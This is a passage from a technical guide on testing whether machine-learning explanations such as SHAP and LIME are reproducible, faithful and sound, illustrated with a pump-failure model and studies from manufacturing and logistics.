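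| Order of arrival | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 18 − 14 = 4 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 30 − 24 = 6 | 24 − 14 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 5 | 11 |

When the pump is compared with others of its type instead of with the whole plant, vibration's contribution falls from 12 points to 5, temperature's rises from 8 to 11, and temperature becomes the leading input. Both calculations are correct, because this pump vibrates heavily for the plant but not for its type, and it runs hot compared with similar pumps. A manager deciding which pumps to inspect first might want the comparison with the whole plant, while a maintenance engineer who already knows that this type vibrates heavily would learn more from the comparison with similar pumps. The dashboard should state the comparison next to the numbers, for example "compared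 with 400 healthy pumps of this type, January to June".

Steady results alone are not a good reason to choose a set of reference data. Hwang and colleagues also tried a method that condenses the training data into 100 typical cases. The attributions then hardly varied between runs, but the condensed data had changed the comparison on which they were based. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three inputs differed notably from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random draws of 100 cases.

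#### Wafers that could not exist

Chip factories show how reference data can be unsuitable for almost any question. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025) studied a burst of one type of defect at a fabrication plant in Albany, New York. The data covered 572 silicon wafers, about half of them defective. Each wafer had 23,498 possible measurements, but on average 94% were missing because the plant measures only a sample of wafers at each step.

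They make two objections to standard SHAP. First, in what they describe as its default setting, the software replaces an absent measurement with that measurement's average over all wafers. Wafers travel in lots that share processing steps, so an average over every lot may not describe any real wafer. Second, SHAP tries the inputs in every combination, including some that correspond to impossible process routes, such as forming a pattern without etching. The model has no examples of such wafers to learn from, but its output for them still counts towards the SHAP values. Rerunning the calculation won't expose either problem, because using the same average and the same impossible routes can give identical numbers every time.

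Miyaguchi and colleagues instead fill each gap with values from wafers in the same lot, giving more weight to wafers that shared more steps. They then add the measurements in the order the plant made them, and score each one by how much adding it changes the predicted chance of a defect. In the original pump example, this would mean keeping one row of the table and dropping the average. If vibration came first, it would get 6 points and temperature would get 14. Temperature would get all 12 points that depend on having both readings, so a late step's score can include points for a problem that an early step helped to create. This convention is reasonable for a production line, but engineers reading the scores need to know that the order affects them.

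Filling the gaps by lot raised the share of defective wafers that the model caught from 75% to 80%. This is better evidence for the gap-filling method than for the scores. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, applied a related method to 787 wafers and traced two jumps in one wafer's defect score to unusually long waits at certain tools. Engineers can investigate a long wait, but it remains only a possible cause until someone shortens it and the defects fall.

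### Equally accurate models with different explanations

If the builder retrains the pump model with a new seed, its accuracy may hardly change while vibration and temperature swap places in the explanation's ranking of inputs. Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The effect is especially likely when inputs carry much the same information, as vibration and temperature do when a failing bearing raises both.

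Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are interchangeable as predictors, no ranking can reflect how much the model relies on each one, stay the same after retraining and put them all in a definite order. Training sometimes produces a model that relies more on one of two such inputs, and sometimes an equally good model that relies more on the other. Any fixed order is therefore wrong for one of the models, and a ranking that matches each model has to change between them. The only way to avoid both problems is to rank the two inputs as tied. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

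They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which in their work reduced reversals to below 1%. They also give a formula for the number of models needed to separate two inputs:

$$M_{\min}=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two inputs' importance, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one retrained model to the next. The 2.71 is 1.645 squared, which leaves a 5% chance of getting the order wrong if the gap is normally distributed. If the gap averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 6, the formula gives 6.1, so seven models are enough. If the gap averages 1 point with the same standard deviation, it takes 98. If the average gap is zero, no number of models will produce a reliable order.

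But an average over 25 models doesn't explain the model that raised tonight's alarm. To find out why that model gave 30%, the engineer needs that model's explanation, even if retraining would change it. The average is more useful for a general claim such as "vibration is a better warning sign than temperature", where the correct answer may be a tie.

How much explanations change also depends on how the builder retrains the model. Apicella and colleagues trained sets of 100 neural networks, changing the starting weights, the order of the training data or the parts of the network that training randomly switches off. They compared networks of similar accuracy on cases where both predicted the same class. On tables of numbers, the closest match to pump readings, new starting weights generally reduced agreement about the top inputs the most, though the differences were smaller for images. A builder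 who only reshuffles the data would probably underestimate how much the explanations can change. Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting how often each input appears among the top few, and treating cases with substantial disagreement as uncertain.

Retraining changes the explanations of some types of model more than others. In the freight study, the stricter measure of top-five overlap between retrained versions averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for the two models built from many decision trees, but 0.38 for a small neural network. Each retraining also used a different random split of the records, so these figures include the effect of slightly different data. The two tree models were also the most accurate, at 86.7% and 86.8%, compared with 83.3% to 85.0% for the others.

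Some of the disagreement among the six models may come from the less accurate ones missing a pattern. The linear model and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination country and product group, while the more accurate models relied more on quantity, price, weight and value.

The simulation in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) is easier to interpret because the correct answer is known. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs and trained five types of model to predict them, all with low error. All five models had the same top two inputs as the formula, in the same order. Two models swapped the third and fourth, whose true values were only one point apart (25 and 24). In this example, changing the type of model only altered the order of inputs with nearly equal values.

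Balfaqih and Arief advise logistics teams to act on inputs that rank at the top in every candidate model, and to treat an input that does so in only one as a hypothesis to check. This is a good rule, but models trained on the same records can share a flaw. If technicians took temperature readings only when they already suspected a fault, every model could rank temperature first.

### When explanation methods conflict

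The last check is to switch explanation methods, because this changes the most. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two (88%) almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that methods disagreed. Twenty-four said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked for differences in the top inputs, their order and their signs.

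The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a criminal-justice dataset with seven inputs, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some cases. For images, agreement depended on how finely the methods divided the picture. The rankings from LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from two other methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

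In a separate online study, researchers showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations chosen because they conflicted. Of the reasons participants gave for relying on one explanation over the other, 33% were about the method's theory or publication date, and 32% were about which result better matched intuition, which is a test only of plausibility.

People often quote this study's finding that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to resolve a conflict. That figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they met such conflicts in their work. Seven of those 12 used personal rules of thumb and five had no clear method. The other two used a quality score. Twelve of the study's 25 participants had also taken part in the interviews, so the two studies are not independent. The evidence shows that the problem is common among people who use these tools, but it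 is too limited to support a precise percentage.

A follow-up by Han and others, cited in the 2024 revision of Krishna and colleagues' paper, helps explain the conflicts. It showed that many popular methods fit a simple linear model around the case but use different neighbourhoods and measures of error. Han and others advise choosing a goal first and then the method that serves it best. Hwang and colleagues' results indicate that some apparent conflicts may be sampling noise within one method, which is a good reason to repeat each method before comparing two.

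Two explanation methods can give the same input opposite signs and both be correct. For one air shipment to Nigeria, Balfaqih and Arief found that SHAP usually gave the quantity a positive value while LIME gave it a negative one. SHAP measured how the shipment's quantity affected the prediction compared with the reference shipments, and LIME measured what a slightly larger quantity would do. Similarly, a pump's temperature could raise its predicted risk well above average, while one more degree would lower the prediction slightly. An operator asking why the risk is high needs the SHAP value, while the LIME value is closer to what an engineer needs when asking how the model would respond to a small adjustment.

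A quality score may not be enough to choose between explanation methods either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares scores meant to help with that choice, and begins with the complaint that there are too many scores as well as too many methods.

### When to check again

An explanation that passed every check can be out of date within months. Retraining or replacing the model should trigger a new check, and so should any change to the explanation software or the reference data. Changes at the plant should also trigger one, including a new or recalibrated sensor, a major overhaul, a different type of pump, a new product or operating speed, and a change in how the plant fills in missing readings. Maintenance staff may never hear about that last change.

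Explanations that simplify the whole model are especially vulnerable to changes in operating conditions. Li proved that such an explanation can be almost as accurate as the original model overall and still fail after a modest shift in the data. Suppose a short list of rules has an overall error rate within 1 percentage point of the full model's, but does 40 points worse on pumps running at low speed. If an extra 20% of the plant's cases come from low-speed running, the rules will do at least 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 points worse than the full model, even though neither the rules nor the model has changed.

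The builder can catch unreported changes by saving perhaps 50 pump records, covering normal running and each common fault, and recalculating their explanations every month and after every update. If the model, the reference data and the saved records are unchanged, the attributions should stay within the range of earlier repeated runs. A larger change suggests that the software or its settings have changed.

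The builder should also monitor the explanations of live alarms, for instance by recording each week how often each input ranks first. Suppose vibration normally ranks first in 60% of 200 weekly alarms. If the alarms are independent, that share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall to 45% is worth investigating. Repeated alarms from one pump are not independent, so the variation between past weeks is a better guide when there are enough weeks to measure it.

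Comparing the two sets narrows down the cause. If the live explanations change but those for the saved records do not, the pumps, the sensors or the operating conditions have probably changed. The change may be legitimate, as when temperature ranks first more often in a hot summer. If both sets change, the builder should first check the model, the reference data and the software.

Reference data that update automatically need particular care. Some systems compare each pump with readings from the previous 30 days, which keeps the comparison current. But if a group of pumps wears out slowly, the worn readings enter the reference data and count as normal. Vibration could then receive fewer points each month while the bearings get worse. Keeping a second, fixed set of readings from healthy pumps would make that wear visible.

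## Checking that the explanation describes the model

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the model. For example, software could list a pump's readings in order of how far each one is from its usual value. The list would never vary between runs and would often look sensible, but the software would not have used the model at all. Similarly, an edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without using a model or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly like some popular heatmaps.

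Tests of faithfulness change the inputs, the model or the training data, or compare the model with a simpler copy.

| Test | What it measures | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter the named inputs | Whether the output depends on them | Seconds per explanation | The altered readings may be unlike anything the model has seen |
| Retrain without the named inputs | Whether they held information that no other input has | At least one full training run | The new model can switch to a related sensor |
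| Randomise the learned weights | Whether the explanation depends on what the model learned | No retraining, but many new explanations | Pure noise passes, and a good explanation may change only partly |
| Plant a known cue | Whether the explanation finds something the model really uses | Preparing data and training a model | Real cues may be harder to find |
| Compare a simple copy with the model | How often the two give the same output | Seconds, once the copy exists | The copy may agree for different reasons |

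### Remove the inputs that the explanation names

The quickest version of this check needs only two altered copies of a case. The tester changes the explanation's top-ranked input in one copy and its bottom-ranked input in the other, by the same amount, and compares how much the output changes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a quality score as the share of cases in which the top-ranked input has the larger effect.

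A deletion test removes inputs one after another, starting with the most important. Removing an input usually means replacing it with an uninformative value, such as a reading from a healthy pump.

In this invented example, a model uses five readings to estimate a pump's risk of failure at 30%, and would estimate 10% if all five were normal. Of the 20 extra percentage points, 12 come from vibration, 5 from temperature, 2 from motor current, 1 from flow and none from oil pressure. The tester doesn't know this breakdown and has two competing explanations. Explanation A ranks vibration, temperature and motor current highest, in that order, while explanation B ranks temperature, motor current and flow highest.

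| Inputs replaced | Risk, following A | Risk, following B | Risk, average of random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 13% | 23% | 22% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% | 18% |
| Average fall over the three steps | 16 points | 6.7 points | 8 points |

Replacing inputs in explanation B's order lowers the risk at every step, but replacing them in random order lowers it more on average, so B's ranking is worse than no ranking. Explanation A does much better than random, and only one random order in 60 would match it. A tester should still repeat this test on a hundred or more alarms, since one pump could be unusual.

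*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), a steel-inspection study, shows why the random column matters. It describes a deletion test in reverse on public images of steel surfaces. The researchers gave a defect classifier only the most relevant pixels of each image, then gradually added the rest. The model's uncertainty rose from about 0.05 with 5% of the pixels to 0.28 with 25%, then fell back to about 0.05. They thought a reliable model should behave this way, because at first it can't recognise anything, then it partly recognises the image, and finally it recognises it with confidence.

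That reading is possible, but the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen pixels, which might well produce a similar curve. The test also measured the model's confidence, not its accuracy. The model's high confidence when 95% of the image was missing is a little worrying.

### Altered inputs that the plant never produces

When a model's output changes on an image with 95% of the pixels missing, the cause may be the loss of information or the strangeness of the image, since no camera in a steel mill takes such pictures. Sensor curves have the same problem. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) gives a SHAP value to each of the 500 points on a force curve. If a tester replaced one point with an average value, the curve could jump in a way that no machine would produce, while the neighbouring points would still show roughly what the missing value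 had been. Replacing a whole stretch with the same stretch from the curve of a good part is usually better, although the joins can look odd too.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) describe a practical way to choose replacement values in *DocXEval*, a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the inputs with each candidate value and kept the value that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any additional damage probably comes from how strange the value is to the model. A plant could compare zeros, averages and readings from healthy pumps in the same way. The method isn't foolproof, because a replacement might also do little damage by leaving some of the information in place.

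A replacement value can also resemble data from one of the classes. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) ran deletion tests on four public datasets, including engine noise and sensor readings from chip-making. The tests worked well for some classes and barely at all for others. The researchers think the models had learned to associate certain replacement values with a particular class. For example, if a pump model treats a zero as a sign of health, replacing readings with zeros will lower the predicted risk for almost any alarm but hardly change it for a healthy pump.

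The tester should report results for alarms and normal cases separately, because an average can hide poor results on one of them. Baer and colleagues also suggest subtracting half the gap between the two classes' scores from the average. An explanation method that scores 1 on alarms and 0 on normal cases has an average of 0.5 but an adjusted score of 0.

### Correlated sensors can hide an important input

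Suppose the original pump, with its 30% risk, gets a second vibration sensor, and the model uses the higher of the two readings. With temperature and at least one vibration reading, the risk is still 30%. With vibration alone, from one sensor or both, it is 16%, and with temperature alone it is 12%.

If the tester replaces one vibration reading, the other is still high and the risk stays at 30%. Testing the sensors one at a time would therefore suggest that vibration doesn't matter. SHAP divides the credit, giving 5 points to each vibration sensor and 10 to temperature. Temperature now ranks first, but when the pump was in the same condition and had only one vibration sensor, vibration led by 12 points to 8.

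The remedy is to treat the two sensors as one input. Replacing both lowers the risk to 12%, and the SHAP values return to 12 and 8. In a real plant, an engineer has to decide which sensors belong together, because related sensors seldom match exactly. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values do not always converge on a consistent explanation, even as two inputs become redundant. *CID* (2025) points out that correlations can also make the output rise partway through a deletion test, so such a rise doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

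Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the usual procedure for images, which is to remove the top-ranked share of pixels from the training images, train new classifiers and look for a steep fall in accuracy. Each share removed requires a new training run, and a comparison with random removal requires more.

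But the new classifier is a different model. If the builder retrained the pump model without one vibration sensor, the new model would probably be just as accurate, even if the original had relied entirely on that sensor. Retraining is therefore a poor way to find out why the existing model raised an alarm, although it works well for testing whether the plant could do without a sensor.

### Randomise what the model learned

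Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for heatmaps in 2018. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculated the heatmap each time. A heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

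The plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which marks broader areas using a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which drops the negative parts of the gradient and gives tidier pictures, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random. People could still make out a bird in the Integrated Gradients heatmap after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but its positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original. Looking at the heatmap was therefore not enough to tell a trained network from a partly randomized one.

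Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that a method may fail the check because of the pictures used. If a picture contains one object, an untrained network's heatmap and a correct heatmap of the trained network may both outline it. They built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed. They concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

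Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. Random noise gets an excellent score, because noise from one network has nothing in common with noise from another. And when the tester randomises only the layers near the output, the earlier layers still filter out the same parts of the picture, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same, which lowers its score. When they tested the methods by covering parts of the images instead, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

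Parts of the original work still hold. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, and researchers still use the check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The principle that an explanation should depend on the model is sound. In a factory, a heatmap that barely changes after randomisation deserves investigation, but passing the check is weak evidence that a heatmap describes the model. Recalculating the heatmap with a new seed, as in the reproducibility check, would at least reveal if it is mostly noise.

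### Plant a cue and look for it

A factory can use the espresso idea on its own data. The builder of a circuit-board model could add a small mark to one corner of most pictures of faulty boards, train a copy of the model on them, and check whether erasing the mark changes the copy's output. If it does, the heatmap should highlight the mark. This check is essential because the copy may not use the mark, in which case a heatmap that doesn't highlight it is correct. *XAI-Units* (2025) applies a similar idea, the unit test from software engineering, to attribution methods.

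In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used planted signals to check the deletion test. They hid a jump, pulse, wave or trend in a known stretch of a noisy 150-point series. The two classes differed only in how strong or how long the signal was. The attributions located the stronger or longer signal more accurately in seven of eight datasets, but the deletion test gave the class with the weaker or shorter signal the better score in six. Across individual cases, the correlation between location accuracy and deletion score was between −0.18 and 0.29.

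A good deletion score is therefore poor evidence that an attribution has found the whole signal. The attribution may still be faithful to the model. A network can recognise a jump from its edges alone, and a faithful attribution would then mark only the edges and miss most of the planted stretch. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It is a good reason to plant a small signal in a factory test, so that the model can't easily use just part of it.

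Some real cues don't show up on heatmaps. A heatmap marks places in an image, so it is badly suited to showing the effect of lighting across the whole image. In the steel study, about 34% of the images that triggered a warning had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the others. An inspector could test the effect of exposure by darkening some correctly classified images and seeing whether the model's answers change. The researchers retrained their two models with altered images, and accuracy rose from about 85% to about 98% for one and from about 88% to about 97% for the other.

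### Compare a simple copy with the original

The usual test for a surrogate, such as a short decision tree that copies the model, is fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same output as the original on cases that were not used to build it. Overall agreement can be misleading when alarms are rare. If the original raises 20 alarms in 1,000 records, a copy that never raises one still agrees 98% of the time. The tester should therefore report how many of the 20 alarms the copy reproduces and how many it raises that the original did not.

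For numerical outputs such as a percentage risk, a common formula is

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference between copy and model}}{\text{variance of the model's output}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the copy does no better than always giving the model's average output. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) uses this formula to grade SHAP values for fault detection in energy systems, comparing their total with the model's output. This comparison can catch a poor approximation, but a correct total isn't evidence that vibration got the right share of the points.

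A copy can also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. If hot pumps usually vibrate, a decision tree that uses only temperature may give the same outputs as a model that uses only vibration. The tester can check for this by changing only the vibration reading and seeing whether both outputs change.

### Quality scores often disagree

Testers have many quality scores to choose from. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar, includes a preliminary count by Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications.

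Two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three well-known scores. The pump with two vibration sensors shows how two of these scores can disagree. Suppose one explanation names only the first vibration sensor and another names only temperature.

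| Score | What the tester does | First vibration sensor | Temperature | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the named input | Risk falls by 14 points | Risk falls by 18 points | Vibration (smaller fall) |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes only the named input | No change | Risk falls by 14 points | Temperature (larger fall) |

Neither result is a mistake. Vibration comes closer to producing the 30% by itself, but the model can manage without that particular sensor.

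The third score is infidelity, which compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that actually happens:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the original set of readings, $s$ is the model's output, $I$ is the amount by which the tester lowers each reading, and $\phi$ gives the predicted effect per unit of each reading. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such changes, and a lower score is better. In the original pump example with one vibration sensor, someone who treats vibration's SHAP value of 12 points as a prediction would expect the risk to fall by 12 points if vibration returned to an uninformative value. It falls by 18, from 30% to 12%, which gives a squared error of 36. This error occurs even though the SHAP values are exact, because they aren't meant to predict the effect of removing a single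 input.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that testers should choose a score based on the explanation's claims and intended use. Their main example is the letter that US lenders must send to refused applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. They examined one bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons and found that the letter's purpose justified some of the method's technical choices but left others open. The approach is sensible, but it won't always identify a single correct score.

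Saifullah and colleagues measured how far 17 quality scores agree by applying them to 13 explanation methods across eight document datasets. Five scores based on removing inputs agreed strongly about which methods were best. Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the other faithfulness scores. Infidelity gave nearly identical results for almost every method, and monotonicity was usually zero because even the slightest bump in a deletion curve counts as a failure.

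The five scores all remove inputs and use the same replacement values, so they could share the same errors, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Occlusion, which came out as most faithful, also works by covering up inputs and watching the output, so it has an advantage on such tests. Speed may also influence the choice of score. On powerful processors, scores that remove inputs in random groups took about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per explanation for document classification, while those that remove them in ranked order took about 3 seconds.

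*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and others which found that popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with each other, and that the best method on one score was often the worst on another. It recommends using several scores and reporting where they disagree. A model's accuracy can't replace these scores. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and a removal method on 32 datasets and found that better predictions did not always come with better explanations.

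A company should decide which score takes priority before it sees the results. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) offers a template for recording what a score measures, what evidence supports it and how it relates to similar scores. When scores diverge, the tester also has to state which property matters most for the intended use, and why. For an operator who will inspect one part of the pump, the most important property might be whether the model's output depends on the first input listed in the explanation.

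### Someone other than the builder should run the tests

A model's builder can make its explanations misleading, on purpose or by accident. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a routine decision about how to present the data to the model can affect the explanations. For instance, the builder may record a pump's age in years or in broad bands.

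Someone other than the builder should therefore choose the test cases, replacement values and quality scores, and should run the model directly instead of relying on the builder's charts. In a small company, this could be an engineer from another team. The builder can still help with the software but should not know in advance which cases the tester will use.

### Explanations written by language models

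When a language model turns SHAP values into sentences, the sentences may misreport the values, or the values may misdescribe the prediction model. The tester should first compare every input, direction and size in the text with the calculated values, then test the values as above. The text could swap vibration and temperature even if the SHAP values had a high fidelity score.

The problem is harder when the same language model makes the decision and writes the reasons. In the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI describes a written explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which "does not necessarily reflect what the model did". Clark's group has a language model write a chain of facts and inferences, asks the model whether it accepts each one, and calls an explanation that passes "faithful". This is a weaker sense of the word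 than an engineer needs, because a model could accept every step of an argument that had no influence on its answer. The procedure can still help people find a wrong fact.

The tests for attributions also work for written explanations. Suppose a language model recommends stopping a pump, and the reason given in its explanation is high vibration. The tester can change the vibration reading in the report, leave everything else alone and see whether the recommendation changes. The tester should also change inputs that the explanation doesn't mention, since it can include a real reason and leave out a more important one.

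A tester can measure such omissions by planting a cue in the model's input. Suppose the tester adds "the night shift thinks it's the bearing" to 100 maintenance reports, and the model's diagnosis changes to a bearing fault in 40 of them. If only 10 of those 40 explanations mention the night shift's opinion, up to 30 have left out something that changed the diagnosis. The tester should also run the unaltered reports several times, because some diagnoses may change by chance. If 5 in 100 switch to a bearing fault without the added sentence, then the sentence probably caused about 35 of the 40 changes, and at least 25 explanations probably left out its influence.

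## Comparing the explanation with expert knowledge and with a plant trial

An explanation can be reproducible and faithful even if the model it describes is bad. If a faulty sensor filled the pump model's training records with wrong temperatures, a faithful explanation will show the model relying on those temperatures. A process engineer has a good chance of noticing this because they know how pumps fail. But engineers can be wrong too, and even when an engineer agrees with the explanation, it takes a trial to show that changing something in the plant would prevent failures.

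### Why "it makes sense" is weak evidence

The simplest expert review is to show someone the explanation and ask whether it makes sense. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists do this. They trained models on 1994 American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and prepared six problems like those data scientists had described in interviews. For one problem, they imitated a common way of filling in missing values by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The models then learned to associate age 38 with high income.

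Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each explored one model. Five had SHAP charts, and six had a readable model that adds up one curve per input. Each person found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Four people noticed the problem with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same job category. They rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at an average of 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

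One participant said of the peak at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result for age matched SHAP's, and was satisfied. The explanation was right about the model and the data did contain the pattern, so comparing the two could not reveal that the data were wrong. To find the error, someone had to ask why people would earn so much more at 38 than at 37.

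Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave 97 of them false explanations, in which the input names had been rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important and vice versa. People who saw the false explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanation was reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

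This is fairly strong evidence that approval doesn't separate true explanations from false ones. It isn't conclusive, because only about 50 people saw each version of the charts and the survey could have missed small differences. Participants also couldn't explore the data themselves and faced no consequences for approving a poor model. A process engineer reviewing a pump model has more at stake and knows the subject better, but may be less used to the charts. Even among these data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on a single-prediction chart meant. Participants who had worked with machine learning longer tended to give lower deployment ratings, which suggests that experience helps.

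Plausibility has some value in judging explanations. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) presents software that learns to reject low-quality explanations. The best of its stripped-down versions relied on plausibility, but the full method beat that version by at least 12% on average.

A rise in plausibility can also be hard to interpret. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that sorted customer complaints for a large company's IT division. Experts judged about 80% of the explanations for its mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% under an earlier method that resembled LIME. The experts said the new explanations showed that most of the mistakes were acceptable. That may be true, but the ratings measure plausibility, so the new explanations could have been persuasive and wrong.

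### When nothing counts against the model

People in a company usually discuss an explanation in a meeting, where their wish to get on with the project can affect what they accept. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) studied this at a large American e-commerce company they call DeepNetwork. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews.

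One project predicted which customers would cancel a service. Only about 30% of the customers flagged by the better of two models went on to cancel. The data science team showed two business analysts a list of the inputs that mattered most, and the team's director asked whether it matched their intuition. "Definitely!" one of them said. "These are things we already focus on." Both had called the results useful within minutes, without looking at any customer accounts.

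The other analyst asked why an input that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the company might already be acting on it so well that it no longer made much difference. This may have been correct, but the team had treated expected inputs as support for the model and now had a reason to excuse a missing one, so it is hard to think of a list that would have counted against the model. The analysts at least agreed to try the predictions in a pilot.

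On another project, DeepNetwork's business staff judged a model a failure because its results only repeated what they already knew. Their reaction is understandable, since an explanation that matches every expectation gives a company nothing new to try.

### Write the expectations down first

The remedy is to decide what would count against an explanation before anyone sees it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for doing this and tried it on scheduling software for a large German maker of household appliances. In the factory, one station builds eight types of semi-finished product in lots of 50 and puts them into a store with limited space. Four other stations finish them. After each lot, a neural network chooses which product to build next. It learned by trial and error from a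 score that penalised letting stocks run so low that a finishing station might stand idle, and switching products, which can mean resetting the machine.

The researchers derived two expectations from that score. The network should be more likely to build a product when demand is high and stock is low, and when it has just built that same product. They measured urgency by dividing the next day's unmet demand by how long the stock would last. At one point, product 5 had no unmet demand, so its urgency was 0, while product 8's was about 1.1 (0.191 ÷ 0.174 in the network's scaled figures). The network switched from product 5 to product 8, as expected.

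They then calculated explanations and compared them with the expectations. The comparison can end in three ways:

- If the explanation matches, the team can give the written expectation to production planners as a plain account of what the network does, and repeat the check as conditions change.
- If it matches only partly, the team looks at the data and at what people know about the process. If these support the explanation, the expectation was incomplete, and the team corrects it and tests it again, preferably on new data.
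- If it still conflicts with what people know, the team checks whether the explanation method suits the problem and tries another. If the conflict remains, the model itself may be at fault, and its developers have to investigate.

SHAP explanations mostly matched the expectations, including in a different week of production. Another method, which multiplies each input by the network's sensitivity to it, clearly matched them for two of the four products the network had built. Its values for the other two were too small to interpret with confidence, and it gave conflicting results in the other week.

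The procedure is good, but the researchers applied it too leniently. They wrote their expectations after studying the same 103 decisions they then explained. The expectations can also conflict. If the network has just built product 5, it may build more of it to avoid a reset or switch because another product is urgent, so a contribution in either direction could fit. When higher long-term demand for product 1 seemed to favour building product 8, the researchers reasoned afterwards that product 8's own stock was probably more urgent. This explanation is plausible, but it resembles the project manager's reply at DeepNetwork.

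More specific expectations would solve most of this problem, because the data could contradict them. For example, the team could write that having just built product 5 should favour building it again when no other product has an urgency above 0.5, and should count against building it again when another product has an urgency above 1.

The trial of the procedure had other weaknesses. Fischer and colleagues could not run the explanation software on the original network, so they rebuilt it, and the copy's choices differed from the original's in five cases. They also did not test whether the explanations helped any production planners.

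### Put some false explanations in the review

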